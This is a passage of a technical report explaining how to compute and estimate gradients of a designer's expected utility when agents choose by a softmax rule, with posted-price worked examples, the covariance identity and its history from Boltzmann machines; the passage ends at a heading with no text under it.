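# Gradients of Expected Utility under Softmax Choice, and Their Use in Learning Mechanisms

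## What is a softmax choice rule, and why does a designer need a gradient through it?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for other people's choices. A *designer*, such as a seller, an auction house or a public agency, sets prices, menus or incentives, and one or more *agents* then choose among the outcomes on offer. Each agent has private information, called its *type*, which most importantly includes how much each outcome is worth to it. The designer knows at most how types are distributed across the population, and looks for the rules that lead to the best results for the designer on average.

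Economists long worked on such problems by hand. Roger Myerson found the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981, but theorists still know almost nothing about the best truthful auction for several items and several bidders, according to *Automated Mechanism Design*, a 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues. An auction is truthful if no bidder gains by misreporting its type. Researchers have therefore turned to computers, first using linear programming and more recently gradient ascent. For gradient ascent, they write the mechanism as a function with adjustable numbers, often the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly nudge those numbers in the direction that raises the designer's expected utility. Finding that direction takes a derivative, which is awkward to compute because it must account for how the agents' choices change when the rules change.

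The designer can adjust a set of numbers θ. An outcome a is worth u(a; θ) to an agent of a given type and u0(a; θ) to the designer. In the simplest case, a seller posts a take-it-or-leave-it price p for one item, so θ is p. A buyer who values the item at v (the buyer's type) gets v − p from buying and 0 from walking away. The seller gets p if the buyer buys and 0 otherwise.

### The rule

The softmax choice rule makes the agent's choice random, with better outcomes more likely:

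P(a) = exp(β·u(a; θ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(β·u(b; θ)), summed over all outcomes b.

The sum Z, which physicists named the partition function, is there to make the probabilities add to one. The number β ≥ 0 is the *sharpness*. For the posted price the rule reduces to

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v − p))).

Suppose v = 0.6 and p = 0.5, so that buying leaves the buyer 0.1 better off. The buyer then buys with probability 0.52 at β = 1, 0.73 at β = 10, and 0.99995 at β = 100. These probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every outcome's utility doesn't change them. They also depend on the unit of utility. If utility is in dollars, β is per dollar, and a seller who switched to cents would have to divide β by 100 to keep the same probabilities.

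At β = 0, utility has no effect and every outcome is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves onto the best outcome. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* notes that outcomes tied for best share it equally. A buyer with v = p buys half the time at any β.

Outcomes need not form a list. In Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization*, a buyer facing m goods picks a point in the cube [0, 1]^m, each coordinate being the probability of receiving one of the goods. The rule then gives a probability density, with the same numerator and with an integral in place of the sum:

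q(a) = exp(β·u(a; θ)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(β·u(b; θ)) db.

As β grows, this density concentrates on the buyer's favourite point. One reason to use a continuum is that a menu listing every bundle soon becomes impractically long. Ten goods make 1,024 all-or-nothing bundles, and thirty make over a billion. But the integral Z is no easier to compute than the sum over a long menu.

### Noisy choosers and smoothed maximisers

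People use this formula for two rather different purposes, and it pays to know which one is in play.

One use of the softmax rule is to describe choosers who are noisy, or who look noisy from outside. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 by assuming that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The softmax rule has this property because Z cancels in the ratio P(a)/P(b), leaving exp(β(u(a) − u(b))). *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* calls Luce's rule one of the most prominent models of random choice. Up to a transformation of the utilities, Luce's rule is the multinomial logit model, which economists fit to data on what people buy.

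The same formula also follows from ordinary utility maximisation with added noise. Suppose the buyer adds a random term ε₁ to the worth of buying and another, ε₀, to the worth of walking away, both drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (also called the extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve) with scale β. The buyer buys when v − p + ε₁ exceeds ε₀, or equivalently when ε₀ − ε₁ is less than v − p. The difference of two such Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, and the chance that it falls below x is 1/(1 + exp(−βx)). Setting x = v − p gives the buying probability above. Bierlaire extends the result to any number of options by using the fact that the largest of several Gumbel-perturbed utilities also has a Gumbel distribution. A choice among many options therefore reduces to a choice between one option and the best of the rest.

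The noise on each option has variance π²/(6β²). At β = 10 that is a standard deviation of about 0.13, or 13 cents for an item worth up to a dollar. Whose noise it is remains open. The textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) splits utility into a part the researcher knows and a part the researcher does not, and treats the unknown part as random. On that account a buyer might be perfectly consistent and the randomness would be the observer's ignorance. The chapter also traces the mathematics. Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are compatible with utility maximisation, Marley showed that extreme value noise produces the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974. (The converse needs at least three options. With only two, as in the posted-price example, some other noise distributions give identical probabilities.)

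The other purpose of softmax is to make training possible when the designer believes, or assumes, that agents maximise exactly, since exact maximisation has no usable derivative. RochetNet, a network that learns a price menu for a single buyer, is a standard example. The buyer gets whichever menu entry is best for them, which makes the mechanism truthful, but in training a softmax replaces the hard maximum. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) multiplies utility by 1,000 inside this softmax. An entry that is better by 0.01 is then about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as its rival, so the softmax closely approximates the exact maximum. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) applies the same replacement to auctions with several bidders.

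The two uses share the same mathematics. *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (2022) describes a neural model of consumer choice that adds random noise to utilities, partly to make training possible, since the usual loss functions otherwise have zero gradient almost everywhere. Adding Gumbel noise amounts to replacing the argmax with a softmax.

For noisy choosers, β is a property of the agents that the designer has to estimate and could get wrong, whereas for smoothed maximisers the designer sets it. Ma and colleagues increase β during training, then drop the softmax and let agents pick their exact optimum once the mechanism is in use.

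The literature's notation is inconsistent, which could cause errors. In the softmax, several papers divide by a parameter, usually called a temperature, instead of multiplying by one. Ma and colleagues multiply by β but also call it a temperature.

| Source | Symbol in the softmax | Conversion to the sharpness β |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | β, "temperature", multiplies | the same |
| Bierlaire | μ, scale parameter, multiplies | β = μ |
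| *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* | κ, multiplies | β = κ |
| *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* | τ, temperature, divides | β = 1/τ |

Bierlaire uses β for the coefficients that measure a person's tastes. In the auction literature it often denotes a bidding strategy, and papers on planning agents use it for the inverse of sharpness. "Score" is also ambiguous. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* uses it for the numbers that go into a softmax. Statisticians use it for the gradient of a log-probability with respect to the parameters, which is the sense that matters for the gradients later in this report. Neither is related to a scoring rule, which is a way of grading forecasts.

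### Why exact maximisation defeats gradient ascent

Suppose the buyer in the posted-price example maximises utility exactly. A buyer with value 0.6 then buys at any price up to 0.6 and at no higher price. The seller's revenue from this buyer rises with slope 1 until the price p reaches 0.6, then drops to zero and stays there with slope 0. The drop is the most important feature of the revenue curve, but the derivative on either side does not reflect it.

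Averaging the slopes over many buyers does not recover the drop in revenue that occurs when the price passes a buyer's value. Suppose values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Expected revenue is the price times the probability that the buyer's value exceeds it, a formula that *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) derives for any distribution of values. Here that gives p(1 − p), which has slope 1 − 2p and peaks at p = 0.5, where the seller earns 0.25 per buyer. If we instead compute the slope for each buyer and then average, buyers with values above p contribute 1 and the others contribute 0. A share 1 − p of buyers have values above p, so the average slope is 1 − p.

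At p = 0.5 the true slope is 0, but the naive slope is 0.5. Raising the price from 0.50 to 0.51 earns an extra cent from the 49% of buyers who still buy, or 0.0049 averaged over all buyers. It also loses the 0.50 paid by each of the 1% of buyers whose values lie between the two prices, or 0.0050 averaged over all buyers. The gain and loss nearly cancel, but the naive slope includes only the gain, because no individual buyer's curve has a slope at the price where that buyer stops buying. A larger sample does not fix this, since it only estimates 1 − p more precisely.

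The naive slope is positive at every price below 1, so gradient ascent never stops raising the price. If it starts at the optimum with a step size of 0.1, the price rises to 0.83 after ten steps and revenue falls to 0.14. After fifty steps the price is above 0.99 and almost nobody buys.

The same problem arises in less artificial settings. In *Learning to Clear the Market*, Shen, Lahaie and Paes Leme (2019) set reserve prices (the minimum a winning bidder must pay) for online advertising. They describe revenue as a training objective that is discontinuous, non-convex and flat over much of its range. For bidders, the error is in the opposite direction. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, a losing bid has slope 0 and a winning bid has slope −1, since the winner could have paid a little less. Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Equilibrium Learning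 in Combinatorial Auctions* that ordinary backpropagation on those slopes drives every bid down to zero. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023) state the general point in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, which is that when payoffs jump, the gradient of the average is not the average of the gradients.

Some methods get around this problem without softmax. Shen and colleagues optimise a different, convex objective, which rewards prices that balance supply and demand. Heidekrüger and colleagues randomly perturb the parameters and estimate a gradient from the changes in average utility. Their method works even where no derivative exists, but each update takes many extra runs of the auction, 64 by default. In a small single-item auction, Kohring and colleagues timed it at about 0.16 seconds per update, compared with 0.01 seconds for differentiating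 a smoothed auction. A seller setting a single price could simply try a hundred prices, so gradients and these alternatives start to matter when θ is the weights of a network.

### What softmax repairs, and what it leaves

Softmax turns the cliff into a slope. For the buyer with value 0.6, at β = 10:

| Price | Revenue, exact maximiser | Probability of buying, softmax | Expected revenue, softmax |
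|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.366 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.342 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.245 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.188 |

The softmax column rises and then falls, so its derivative now reflects the chance that the buyer leaves. If the buyer is really an exact maximiser, a designer who optimises against the softmax charges too little, because the best price for the smoothed buyer is about 0.47, well below 0.6. The gap shrinks as β grows.

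The naive calculation still fails after smoothing. Suppose the seller draws a choice from the softmax rule, buy or walk away, and differentiates the revenue from that choice with respect to price. The derivative is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a sale. This still omits the part of the slope that comes from changing probabilities. With a short menu, the seller can list every outcome, weight its revenue by its probability, and differentiate the whole sum, probabilities included, as RochetNet does. With thirty goods, or with a continuum of outcomes, nobody can evaluate the sum or the integral.

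So the designer needs to know which direction to move θ. It must be able to compute that direction from a sample of types and a sample of choices for each type, and the direction must account for how choices shift as θ changes. Ma and colleagues build their method on the observation that updating the parameters takes a stream of samples and an unbiased estimate of the gradient, but doesn't require knowing the expected utility itself.

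## How is the gradient derived, and what happens to the partition function?

Suppose for now that there is one agent, whose type is known. The designer wants the gradient of its expected utility, F(θ) = E[u0(a; θ)], where the agent draws the outcome a from the softmax rule. The parameters θ change both u0 and the choice probabilities, and the derivation has to include both effects without using the value of the partition function Z.

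### The derivation

Write F as a sum over outcomes, Σ P(a)·u0(a; θ), and apply the product rule:

∇F = Σ P(a)·∇u0(a; θ) + Σ u0(a; θ)·∇P(a).

The sum on the left is an average over the agent's choices, E[∇u0]. This is the *direct term*: what the designer gains if θ moves and nobody changes their choice. The sum on the right is not yet an average, because it weights outcomes by ∇P(a) and not by P(a). The derivative of a logarithm fixes that. Since ∇log P = ∇P/P, we can replace ∇P with P·∇log P, and the sum becomes

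E[u0·∇log P].

The quantity ∇log P(a) is the score. Taking logs of the softmax rule gives log P(a) = β·u(a; θ) − log Z, so

∇log P(a) = β·∇u(a; θ) − ∇log Z.

This looks like the point where the method should get stuck, because Z runs over every outcome. But its log has a convenient derivative:

∇log Z = ∇Z/Z = Σ [exp(β·u)/Z]·β·∇u = β·Σ P(a)·∇u(a; θ) = β·E[∇u].

Dividing exp(β·u) by Z simply gives back the probability P(a). An intractable sum has become an average over the agent's choices, and a designer can estimate an average by watching or simulating choices. The score is therefore

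∇log P(a) = β·(∇u(a; θ) − E[∇u]),

and substituting it into the product rule gives the covariance identity:

∇F = E[∇u0] + β·E[u0·(∇u − E[∇u])] = E[∇u0] + β·Cov(u0, ∇u).

The β·Cov(u0, ∇u) part is the *response term*, the change in the designer's utility caused by shifts in choices. When θ has many coordinates, each coordinate has its own covariance, and u0 is the same in all of them. For a continuum of outcomes, integrals replace the sums and nothing else changes.

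### What the signs mean

The response term for one coordinate of θ is positive if raising that parameter helps the agent more on outcomes the designer likes than on outcomes the designer dislikes, where the designer likes an outcome if it earns more than the designer's current average. Gradient ascent then raises the parameter, which makes the designer's preferred outcomes more attractive, so the agent picks them more often. If an outcome earns the designer 5 and the average is 7, making that outcome more attractive lowers that average.

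The response term is zero if u0 is the same for every outcome, because the designer then doesn't care what the agent picks. It is also zero if ∇u is the same for every outcome, because changing the parameter then doesn't change how the agent compares them.

### The posted price, worked through

Suppose a buyer values the item at 0.8, the price is 0.5 and β = 10. Buying gives the buyer a utility of 0.3 and walking away gives 0, so the weights exp(β·u) are about 20.09 and 1. The partition function Z is their sum, about 21.09, so the buyer buys with probability 0.9526.

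| | Buy | Walk away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9526 | 0.0474 | |
| Seller's utility u0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4763 |
| Slope of u0 in the price | 1 | 0 | 0.9526 |
| Slope of the buyer's u in the price | −1 | 0 | −0.9526 |
| Score | −0.474 | 9.526 | 0 |

The direct term is 0.9526, the probability of a sale, because the seller collects the higher price whenever there is a sale. The response term is the average of u0 times the score. Walking away contributes nothing because u0 is zero there, which leaves 0.9526 × 0.5 × (−0.474) = −0.2259. The gradient is 0.9526 − 0.2259 = 0.7267.

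A finite difference confirms the gradient. Expected revenue is 0.4755589 at a price of 0.499 and 0.4770123 at 0.501, and the difference divided by 0.002 is 0.7267. The seller should therefore raise the price. Gradient ascent would raise it to about 0.63, where expected revenue is 0.53.

### What goes wrong if Z stays constant

Z is the same for every outcome, but it changes with the price. If the seller treats Z as a fixed number, the score becomes β·∇u, with no mean subtracted. The response term is then 10 × 0.9526 × 0.5 × (−1) = −4.76, about twenty times too large. The total gradient is −3.81 instead of +0.73, so the seller would cut the price when it should raise it.

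The missing term is −E[u0]·∇log Z. Here ∇log Z is −9.526, so the term is +4.54 and cancels nearly all of the −4.76. Raising the price from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the weight on buying from 20.09 to 18.17 and Z from 21.09 to 19.17, so the probability of buying becomes 0.948. Holding Z at 21.09 would instead give 0.862 for buying and 0.047 for walking away. These add up to only 0.909, and the missing nine points of probability would be wrongly counted as lost sales.

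Holding the partition function Z constant causes an error that further training doesn't correct. The computed gradient becomes P(buy)·(1 − β·p), which is zero at p = 1/β whatever the buyer's value. At β = 10, gradient ascent settles at a price of 0.10 and earns about 0.10 per buyer, less than a fifth of what the best price earns.

### Which factor to centre

The derivation subtracted the mean from ∇u. It could as well have subtracted the mean from u0:

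Cov(u0, ∇u) = E[u0·(∇u − E[∇u])] = E[(u0 − E[u0])·∇u].

In the example, centring u0 gives 0.9526 × (0.5 − 0.4763) × (−1) = −0.0226, and multiplying by β gives −0.2259 again. The two forms agree because a centred factor averages to zero, so subtracting a constant from the other factor doesn't change the average of their product. Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026) prove the equality line by line in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* and build their method on it, for reasons related to which samples a designer can collect.

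One of the two factors must be centred on its mean, though. Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026), in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, derive the same gradient for chips that sample physically from softmax-like distributions, and they warn about a mistake in this step. Statisticians often subtract an arbitrary constant b, a *baseline*, from the reward to reduce noise. This is harmless when the reward multiplies the full score, which averages to zero, but when the reward multiplies the bare gradient β·∇u, only b = E[u0] gives the right answer.

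In the posted-price example, suppose the seller uses the bare gradient with a baseline of b = 0.4, which is close to the true mean of 0.476. The response term is then 10 × 0.9526 × 0.1 × (−1) = −0.9526. This exactly cancels the direct term, so the seller wrongly concludes that 0.50 is already the best price.

### What cancels, and what matters only as a product

Adding the same amount c(θ) to the agent's utility for every outcome doesn't change the probabilities. It doesn't change the response term either, because it adds the same ∇c to every ∇u, and adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its covariance with another.

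The cancellation applies only to the agent's side. For example, the pricing network of Ma and colleagues charges f(x; θ) − f(0; θ) for outcome x, so that receiving nothing is free. Since f(0; θ) is the same whatever the buyer picks, its gradient cancels in the response term. But it still reduces the seller's revenue on every outcome, so its gradient stays in the direct term.

The sharpness β and the utility u appear in the probabilities only as the product β·u, so doubling u and halving β leaves the choice probabilities, the score and the gradient unchanged. The earlier change from dollars to cents is the same kind of rescaling, as long as the designer keeps u0 and θ in their original units.

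The identity as written also assumes that β doesn't depend on θ. It might. A seller who redesigns a confusing menu could make buyers better at spotting their best option, which would raise β. The score then contains the gradient of the whole product, β·∇u + u·∇β, and the identity gains a term:

∇F = E[∇u0] + β·Cov(u0, ∇u) + Cov(u0, u)·∇β.

*A convexity property of expectations under exponential weights* (2007) proves in three lines that the derivative of an average with respect to the multiplier in the exponent is a covariance. In the example, Cov(u0, u) is 0.0068, so raising the sharpness β by one unit is worth about 0.7 cents per buyer if the item is priced in dollars. A designer who raises β on a schedule during training, as Ma and colleagues do, doesn't need the extra term, because the schedule doesn't depend on θ.

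### When the derivation is valid

The derivation moves a gradient inside a sum or an integral. For a finite list of outcomes, this requires only that u and u0 be differentiable in θ. A continuum of outcomes requires further conditions, and sources differ in how fully they state them. *Parallel Tempering on Optimized Paths* (2021), which uses the same algebra to tune a sampling method, explicitly assumes that the exchange is valid. *The Thermodynamic Variational Objective* (2019) assumes the usual regularity conditions for score-based estimators. Ma and colleagues write that the identity holds "universally".

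The derivative can be moved inside the integral if Z is finite and, for all θ near the current value, a single integrable function bounds the size of the θ-derivatives of exp(β·u) and u0·exp(β·u). This step is valid in the setting of Ma and colleagues, where outcomes fill a bounded cube and prices are continuous. The network's maximum operations put kinks in the price, but for almost all parameter values the kinks occupy no volume in the cube and so add nothing to the integral.

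The condition can fail in other settings. For example, a buyer might choose any quantity q ≥ 0 at unit price p and get utility (v − p)·q. If p < v, Z is infinite and no softmax distribution exists.

The identity also fails, less obviously, when θ changes which outcomes are available. Suppose a seller sets a cap c on quantity, the buyer picks q between 0 and c, and the seller's utility is q. With β = 0 the buyer picks uniformly, so the seller's expected utility is c/2 and its derivative with respect to c is 1/2. The identity gives zero because neither u nor u0 depends on c. It omits the contribution from the upper limit of the outcome space, which moves with c. One remedy is to let the buyer choose a fraction s between 0 and 1 and define the quantity as s·c. The outcome space is then fixed, c appears in the utilities, and the direct term is E[s] = 1/2, the correct derivative.

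If u0 jumps, its derivative leaves out the effect of the jump, which is the same problem that arises with exact maximisers. For example, if the designer gets a subsidy whenever its price is below some threshold, the derivative of u0 doesn't include the loss of the subsidy, and softmax choice by the agent doesn't fix this.

### The agent's smoothed maximum

Z has a meaning of its own. Define

W(θ) = (log Z)/β.

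For a list of n outcomes, W lies between the agent's highest utility and that utility plus (log n)/β, so it approaches the maximum as β grows. Economists who fit logit models call it the logsum. In the example W is 0.3049, against a true maximum of 0.3. (On a continuum such as the unit cube W falls below the maximum instead, because the agent's favourite point has neighbours that are nearly but not quite as good.)

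W is also the maximum value of an optimisation problem in which the agent picks a probability distribution over outcomes. The objective is average utility plus 1/β times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Movellan (2007), in *A Minimun Velocity Approach to Learning*, gives an informal proof that the softmax distribution is the optimum, using the physics version of the problem, in which the system minimises free energy. In the example, the buyer's average utility is 0.2858 and the entropy bonus is 0.0191, which add up to 0.3049.

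The gradient of W follows from the formula for ∇log Z:

∇W = E[∇u].

The gradient of the agent's own smoothed objective, W, has no covariance term, so the designer can compute it by differentiating utility with choices held fixed and then averaging. This is the envelope theorem. The softmax probabilities already maximise average utility plus an entropy bonus, so a small shift in them has no first-order effect on that sum. In the example, the buyer's average utility falls with price at a rate of 1.0881, faster than the 0.9526 that fixed choices would give, because some buyers stop buying and lose their surplus of 0.3. The entropy bonus rises at a rate of 0.1355, so W falls at exactly the fixed-choice rate of 0.9526.

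The shortcut fails for the designer because the agent isn't maximising u0. The seller loses 0.5 whenever a buyer leaves, and no entropy bonus offsets that loss. Applying the shortcut gives E[∇u0] = 0.9526, the naive slope that drove the price towards 1 in the earlier example with exact maximisers. The shortcut is valid if the designer's goal is the agent's smoothed welfare W, but not if it is the agent's plain average utility, since ∇E[u] = E[∇u] + β·Cov(u, ∇u).

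The covariance identity can also be derived from W. Suppose the agent chooses according to u + ε·u0, where u0 is the designer's utility, and call the smoothed maximum W(θ, ε). Its derivative in ε at ε = 0 is the designer's objective, E[u0]. Its gradient in θ is the average of ∇u + ε·∇u0, and differentiating that average in ε at ε = 0 gives E[∇u0] + β·Cov(u0, ∇u). The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so this is the gradient of E[u0]. Both the objective and its gradient are therefore derivatives of log Z, but computing them doesn't require evaluating log Z.

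### Many types and several agents

A real seller faces buyers with different values, so the designer's objective is the average of F over types, and its gradient is the average of the per-type gradients. The covariance has to be taken within each type. Suppose half the buyers value the item at 0.8 and half at 0.6, with the price at 0.5 and β = 10. The response terms are −0.226 and −0.983, which average −0.604. Computing a single covariance from the pooled sales records gives −0.666. This is too large in magnitude because pooling treats the difference in purchase rates between the two groups as an effect of price. Ma and colleagues avoid this by sampling type profiles and keeping a separate expectation for each.

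Now suppose several agents face the mechanism at once, each choosing its own part of the outcome. Agent i picks a_i with sharpness β_i and utility u_i(a_i; θ), and the agents' random draws are independent. The joint probability is the product of the individual ones, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum:

P(a_1, …, a_n) = exp(Σ β_i·u_i(a_i; θ)) / (Z_1·Z_2·…·Z_n).

This is again a softmax, with S = Σ β_i·u_i in the place of β·u. The derivation goes through unchanged and gives

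∇F = E[∇u0] + Cov(u0, ∇S) = E[∇u0] + Σ β_i·Cov(u0, ∇u_i).

Ma and colleagues call S the affine social welfare because it is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Each agent contributes its own response term. If the designer's utility is a plain sum of what it earns from each agent, the covariance between one agent's payment and another agent's utility is zero, and the problem splits into n separate problems.

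The gradient doesn't split into independent terms for each agent when the designer's utility depends on their choices jointly. In the auctions that Ma and colleagues study, the seller pays a one-time cost to produce a good and can then copy it for everyone who wants it. Suppose the buyers with values 0.8 and 0.6 both face a price of 0.5, and production costs 0.3 if at least one of them buys. Losing the first buyer costs the seller 0.5 in revenue but saves the 0.3 if the second buyer isn't buying either, which happens 27% of the time. The average loss is therefore 0.419, and the first buyer's response term shrinks from −0.226 to −0.189. The second buyer's shrinks only from −0.983 to −0.955, because the first buyer nearly always buys and the production cost is rarely avoidable. The direct term, the expected number of sales, is 1.684, so the whole gradient is 0.539. The covariance with u0 already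 accounts for these interactions.

The derivation requires each agent's utility to depend on its own choice and not on what the others choose. Prices may vary with the other agents' types, as they do in Ma and colleagues' mechanisms, because types are fixed before anyone chooses. If agents compete for one item or crowd each other out, each agent's choice probabilities depend on everyone else's, and the gradient needs a further correction for that dependence.

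### Where the identity comes from

In physics, a softmax distribution describes a system at a fixed temperature, with energy in place of negative utility and β as the inverse temperature. Such a system's response to a small disturbance is proportional to how much it already fluctuates. For example, a body's heat capacity is proportional to the variance of its energy. The response term is a relation of the same kind, in which the disturbance is a price change and the covariance measures how the seller's revenue and the buyer's price sensitivity fluctuate together.

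Part of the identity entered machine learning with the Boltzmann machine, a network of on/off units joined by weighted links that settles into low-energy states more often than high-energy ones. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) gives the derivative of a state's log-probability with respect to the weight between two units. To compute it, take 1 if both units are on in that state and 0 otherwise, subtract the fraction of the time both are on at equilibrium, and divide by the temperature T. This is the score, β·(∇u − E[∇u]), with β = 1/T, and the equilibrium term comes from ∇log Z. The paper's learning rule raises a weight if the two units are on together more often when the network is shown data than when it runs freely.

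A state's log-probability depends on every weight in the network through Z, yet each weight's update needs only the behaviour of the two units it joins. This simplicity, which Hinton (2007) calls surprising in *Boltzmann Machines*, carries over to mechanisms. But he also notes that a large network can take a long time to reach equilibrium, and that the learning signal is noisy because it is a difference between two sampled averages.

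Ackley and colleagues wanted the network to match data, so they had no separate designer's utility, and no covariance with one. *A Learning Theorem for Networks at Detailed Stochastic Equilibrium* (Movellan, 1998) added both. It gives conditions under which the gradient for each parameter is a covariance between an evaluator shared by the whole network and a local variable that doesn't depend on the learning goal. In this report's notation, the evaluator is u0 and the local variable is one coordinate of ∇u. Movellan noted that the theorem covers any system with a Boltzmann-like equilibrium, and applied it to four learning goals, including reinforcement learning.

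Later authors rederived the identity in various fields. *The Thermodynamic Variational Objective* gives it in full, including the direct term, for training probabilistic models. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) uses an argument related to the ε argument above. In that paper, the designer's loss nudges a physical system, and the exact gradient comes from integrating covariances as the nudge grows from zero to full strength. It credits Massar and Mognetti with closely related results from the same year.

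Ma and colleagues brought the identity into mechanism design in June 2025, in the first version of their paper, and called it the "covariance trick". They present it as a new technique, but the same algebra had appeared at least six years earlier. Their new use of it was to train a pricing rule over a continuum of outcomes without listing any of them. Kudo and colleagues arrived at a "Boltzmann covariance trick" for a designer who shapes a planning agent's environment, and they credit Movellan's theorem in a footnote. The two groups use different notation.

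| Source | In place of β·u | In place of u0 | Direct term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley and colleagues | −E/T (energy E, temperature T) | none, since the goal is to match data | none |
| *The Thermodynamic Variational Objective* | log of the unnormalised density | f, which may contain the parameters | yes |
| Amico and colleagues | −E | F, a reward without parameters in it | zero |
| Ma and colleagues | Σ β_i·u_i | u0 | yes |
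| Kudo and colleagues | Q_F/β, the agent's long-run value of an action | Q_L, the designer's long-run value of that action | yes |

Kudo and colleagues use β for the inverse of the sharpness, so their response term has 1/β where Ma and colleagues have β. Copying the formula without converting β would make the response term wrong by a factor of the square of the sharpness, which is 100 at a sharpness of 10.

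## How is the gradient estimated from samples of choices?

The covariance identity expresses the gradient in terms of averages over the agent's choices. A designer who can list every outcome can compute these averages exactly, but otherwise they must be estimated from sampled choices. The direct term is easy to estimate because it is a plain average. The response term needs more care because a covariance contains a product of two averages, and multiplying two estimates made from the same sample gives a biased estimate of that product.

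### Short menus need no estimator

When the menu is short, the designer can differentiate the whole sum of revenues weighted by probabilities. Automatic differentiation, software that applies the chain rule to a program, includes the response term, so the designer doesn't have to write it out. For the posted price with v = 0.8, p = 0.5 and β = 10, it returns 0.7267, the same as the hand calculation.

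At β = 1,000, the sharpness RochetNet uses, a utility of 0.8 requires computing exp(800), which overflows double precision. Standard softmax routines avoid this by subtracting the highest utility from every utility before exponentiating, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Computing the exact gradient over a menu of n options takes n evaluations of the payoff function, which is impractical when that function is a neural network (Wang and Bui, 2026, *Beyond ReinMax*).

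### Two choices per buyer

Ma and colleagues estimate the gradient from just two choices. For one type, draw y and z independently from the softmax rule and compute

g = ½[∇u0(y) + ∇u0(z)] + ½[u0(y) − u0(z)]·β[∇u(y) − ∇u(z)].

Neither part contains Z. The left-hand part estimates the direct term. The right-hand part compares y with z, and if y earned the designer more than z did, it moves θ in a direction that makes y more attractive to the agent relative to z.

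The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many draws is the true gradient. For the direct term this is immediate, because y and z each follow the softmax rule. For the response term, write A for u0 and B for one coordinate of ∇u, and expand the product:

½E[(A(y) − A(z))(B(y) − B(z))] = ½(E[A(y)B(y)] + E[A(z)B(z)] − E[A(y)B(z)] − E[A(z)B(y)]).

The matched terms each equal E[AB], and the crossed terms each equal E[A]·E[B] because y and z are independent. This leaves the covariance, E[AB] − E[A]·E[B].

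The proof needs y and z to be independent, though only for the crossed terms. Suppose a faulty sampler makes z a copy of y 30% of the time. The copies contribute nothing to the comparison, so the estimated response term is 30% too small on average, and drawing more such pairs doesn't correct it. This matters when a designer generates choices by running a random process step by step, because successive states resemble each other.

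In the posted-price example, a pair can come out in three ways:

| Pair | Probability | Direct part | Response part | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two purchases | 0.9074 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One purchase, one refusal | 0.0904 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Two refusals | 0.0022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.9074 − 2 × 0.0904 = 0.7267, which equals the gradient, but no single pair gives an estimate close to it. The standard deviation is 0.86, larger than the gradient, and 9% of pairs give the wrong sign. Only those pairs carry information about buyers leaving. The noise is tolerable because a training step averages over many types. With a thousand buyers like this one, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.03.

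### More draws, and what to divide by

With K independent choices a_1, …, a_K the estimator becomes

g = (1/K)·Σ ∇u0(a_k) + (1/(K − 1))·Σ [u0(a_k) − ū0]·β∇u(a_k),

where ū0 is the average of u0 over the K choices. The right-hand sum is β times the ordinary sample covariance, and at K = 2 the formula reduces to the paired estimator. It centres u0 and leaves ∇u alone, which saves a lot of work. Centring u0 means storing K numbers, whereas centring ∇u directly would mean storing K vectors, each as long as the list of network weights.

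Dividing by K instead of K − 1 shrinks the response term by a factor of (K − 1)/K. People who train language models by reinforcement learning know this error well. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics chips, derives the factor and attributes it to including each sample's own reward in the average subtracted from that reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat it as harmless in practice because it multiplies the whole gradient, so the learning rate can compensate for it.

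A mechanism designer can't rely on that argument, because the factor multiplies the response term but not the direct term. This changes their relative weight, which no learning rate can correct. With K = 2 and the wrong divisor, the average estimate in the example is 0.84 instead of 0.73. Gradient ascent then settles at a price of about 0.71 instead of 0.63, and revenue per buyer is 0.507 instead of 0.533. With K = 10, the price is 0.64 and the loss in revenue is negligible.

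For a fixed number of choices, it is usually better to draw two from each of many types than many from each of a few. In the example, ten choices from one buyer give a standard deviation of 0.373, and splitting the same ten choices into five pairs gives 0.385. (If u0 and ∇u were normally distributed, the gap would be wider, and pairing could nearly double the variance of the response term.) That small gain usually doesn't make up for sampling only a fifth as many types, because different types have different gradients.

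With several buyers, the estimator of Ma and colleagues has avoidable noise. It draws two complete sets of choices and multiplies the difference in the designer's total utility by the difference in the agents' weighted utilities. Each buyer's price sensitivity is therefore multiplied by revenue differences that other buyers caused. These products average to zero but add variance. With ten buyers like the one in the example, the true gradient is 7.27 and the standard deviation of the estimate from one joint pair of draws is 4.07. Comparing each buyer's two choices separately reduces this to 2.72. Separate comparisons work only when the designer's utility is a sum over buyers, so a shared production cost would require the joint estimator.

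### The surrogate loss

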